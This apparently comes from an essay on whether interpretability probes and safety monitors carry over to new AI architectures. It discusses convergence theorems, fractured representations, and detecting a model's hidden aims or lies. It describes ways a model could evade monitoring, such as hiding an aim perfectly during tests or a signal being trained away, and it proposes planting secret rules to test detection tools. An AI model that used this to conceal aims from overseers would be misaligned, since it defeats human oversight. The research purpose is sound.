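The best theoretical argument that linear tools will suffice comes from the output layer. Language models typically give word i a probability proportional to exp(u_i·h), where h is the final activation and u_i is the word's unembedding vector. Suppose two models with d-dimensional final activations h and h′ assign exactly the same probabilities. Comparing each word with a reference word, numbered 0, gives

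(u_i − u₀)·h = (u′_i − u′₀)·h′

Now take d other words and make the differences u_i − u₀ the rows of a matrix D, and do the same for the second model to get D′. Then D h = D′ h′, so

h = D⁻¹ D′ h′

The same linear map therefore relates the two models on every text, so any linear probe on one has an exact counterpart on the other. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) presents a general version of this theorem, which requires the words to be varied enough that D is invertible. The proof does not depend on how either model computes h, so it would also apply to an architecture nobody has built.

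However, the theorem covers only the final activation, and it requires equal widths and identical predictions. If D is nearly singular, small differences in the predictions can become large differences in h. Probes for plans or hidden aims often read from middle layers, which the theorem does not cover.

As the seven-input example showed, even near-perfect similarity in those layers would not guarantee that both networks have the direction a probe needs. Sparse autoencoders also depend on activations breaking down into separate, meaningful features, and *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the strong version of that assumption.

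### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks with the same architecture can behave identically and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm bred the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues trained the other, which has the same architecture, from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

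The pictures look the same, but the networks produce them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity with separate mechanisms, and entangled, because things that should vary independently affect one another.

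Fracture would be a problem for probes, since a direction fitted in one context might not work in another. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same flaw. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Wrong answers alone are weak evidence about what happens inside a model. Kumar and colleagues also cite a more direct analysis of a model trained on Othello moves, which found rules that applied only to particular squares instead of general rules of the game.

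Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained skull network when they examined its principal components and when they changed its weights in random directions. They were checking whether the network would look orderly after a rotation, in which case a probe could still find the right direction.

A more serious objection is that the two networks came from different search methods, so the experiment doesn't show that two networks trained by gradient descent would differ from each other. They might even be fractured in similar ways. Drawing one picture is also a narrow task, while the arguments for convergence concern large networks that learn many tasks.

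Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation. They suggest that this may happen in some cases of grokking, when a network that has memorised its training examples later switches to a general rule. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly describes the network's responses after grokking as the product of one shared algorithm. But grokking depends on the training settings. Kumar and colleagues also expect fracture to be most common where data are scarce, and examples of a model concealing its own aims may well be scarce.

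Several well-organised representations usually fit the same training data, as Lehman and Stanley (2026) point out in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. For example, the values of y = |x| between −1 and 1 could belong to a single V shape or to a repeating zigzag. At x = 1.5, the V gives 1.5 and the zigzag gives 0.5. Two networks could each learn a well-organised representation and match on all the training data, yet differ in the unfamiliar situations where a safety monitor matters most.

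Like Braun and colleagues' elephant, the skull example shows only that such a result is possible. Direct comparisons of language models have found many shared features. A new architecture could reduce fracture or make it worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a mixture-of-experts model might keep independent abilities apart, or might learn the same principle separately in several experts.

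### A model's concepts of its own aims

Shared reality can explain why two models both represent dogs, since both learned from data about dogs. It can also explain why probes for harmful requests work on many models. But it can't explain why two models would both represent a hidden aim, because one may have such an aim and the other may not.

Human writing is full of deception, so language models probably converge on the general concept of it. But whether a particular model is deceiving someone at the moment is a fact about that model, and a hidden aim can fail the natural latent conditions. Suppose X₁ is a model's behaviour in tests and X₂ is its behaviour in ordinary use. If an aim affects both, an observer might be able to work it out from either, as the redundancy condition requires. If the model hides the aim perfectly in tests, X₁ contains no trace of it, so redundancy fails and the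 theorem no longer guarantees that another system's variables capture the aim.

Defenders of the premise can reasonably reply that a model which has learned what lying is may reuse that concept when it lies, because this is simpler than forming a new one. Lying convincingly also requires keeping track of the truth and of what the listener believes, and both are facts about the world. Probes for these concepts might therefore help detect the model's own lies.

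This is plausible, but the deception tests described earlier can't confirm it because they involved only induced lies. Logistic probes for sycophancy lost most of their above-chance accuracy when carried over, which suggests that behaviour can differ between models.

### Where to look and what to change

Convergence results don't show where in a new system a concept will appear. Mamba's recurrent state can hold information that is no longer readable in its residual stream, and a new design could add other places, such as an external memory or weights that change during use. This gap in the evidence is probably the easiest to close, because engineers can list these places from the new system's code, though they can't infer the list from earlier models.

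Finding a readable concept still doesn't show that it drives behaviour. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary observations but differ under intervention. In the smallest linear transducers, every direction of the state affects some possible later output, because otherwise a smaller transducer could do the same job. Trained networks are not this compact. Wang and Reid, for example, removed readable directions from Mamba-2's state without losing any correct answers.

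A monitor can still work despite this, as long as the readable signal continues to accompany the behaviour. But if the signal plays no part in producing the behaviour, further training could remove the signal without changing the behaviour.

### Tests that could replace the inference

Once the new system exists, researchers can test the tools directly instead of relying on convergence. They should first list every place that carries information from one layer, token or step to the next. To check the list, they can run the system on two different texts and copy the contents of every listed place from the first run into the second. If the list is complete, the second run will continue exactly as the first would have, given the same further input and random numbers. If it continues differently, some information is travelling through an unlisted place, so a probe's failure to detect a concept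 proves little. It also counts against a monitor if it misses a concept that is readable somewhere the monitor doesn't look.

The next test is to plant a known concept and try to recover it. Researchers could train one copy of the system to follow a secret rule, such as recommending a certain company whenever a prompt mentions a date, and leave another copy unchanged. A separate team would then apply the tool without knowing which copy has the rule. For a probe, which needs labelled examples, this team could start from a list of possible rules. If the altered copy clearly follows the rule but the team can't identify it, that counts against the tool. Success is less informative, because a planted rule may stand out more than one that develops on its own. Cifuentes similarly suggests training models on data from a known linear transducer and then looking for that transducer inside them.

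Researchers should also check a tool's readings by editing the system. They can add or remove the direction a probe uses and compare the effect with that of random directions that disturb unrelated text equally. If the probe is accurate but editing its direction changes the behaviour no more than random edits do, there is no evidence that the direction drives the behaviour, and it is a poor choice for steering. If adding the direction produces the behaviour but removing it doesn't stop it, the system may also store the concept somewhere else. Researchers should try several kinds of edit, since one may work where another fails.

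Olah and colleagues worked out from the weights how earlier units produce each curve detector, and checked that later units use it to detect shapes such as circles. They also recreated the detectors by setting the weights by hand.

For deception and sycophancy, the labels have to come from what the new system does. The most useful examples are repeated runs on the same prompt in which the system sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. The probe has to read activations from the answer, because those from the prompt are the same in every run. Suppose half of the prompts lead to a lie 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that only recognises the type of prompt would have an AUROC of 0.90 overall, but 0.5 among runs on the same prompt. A gap like this would count against the probe as a lie detector.

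The tests also need cases where the tool should detect nothing, such as an untrained network, the copy without the planted rule, or a probe trained on shuffled labels. If the tool detects as much in these cases as in the real ones, its results come from the method, not from anything the system learned.

False alarms matter especially when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 out of a million answers are deceptive, and a monitor catches 9 of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms will be real. A monitor for rare deception needs to be tested on far more than 300 honest answers, because even if none of those 300 caused a false alarm, we could not rule out a rate of nearly 1% with 95% confidence.
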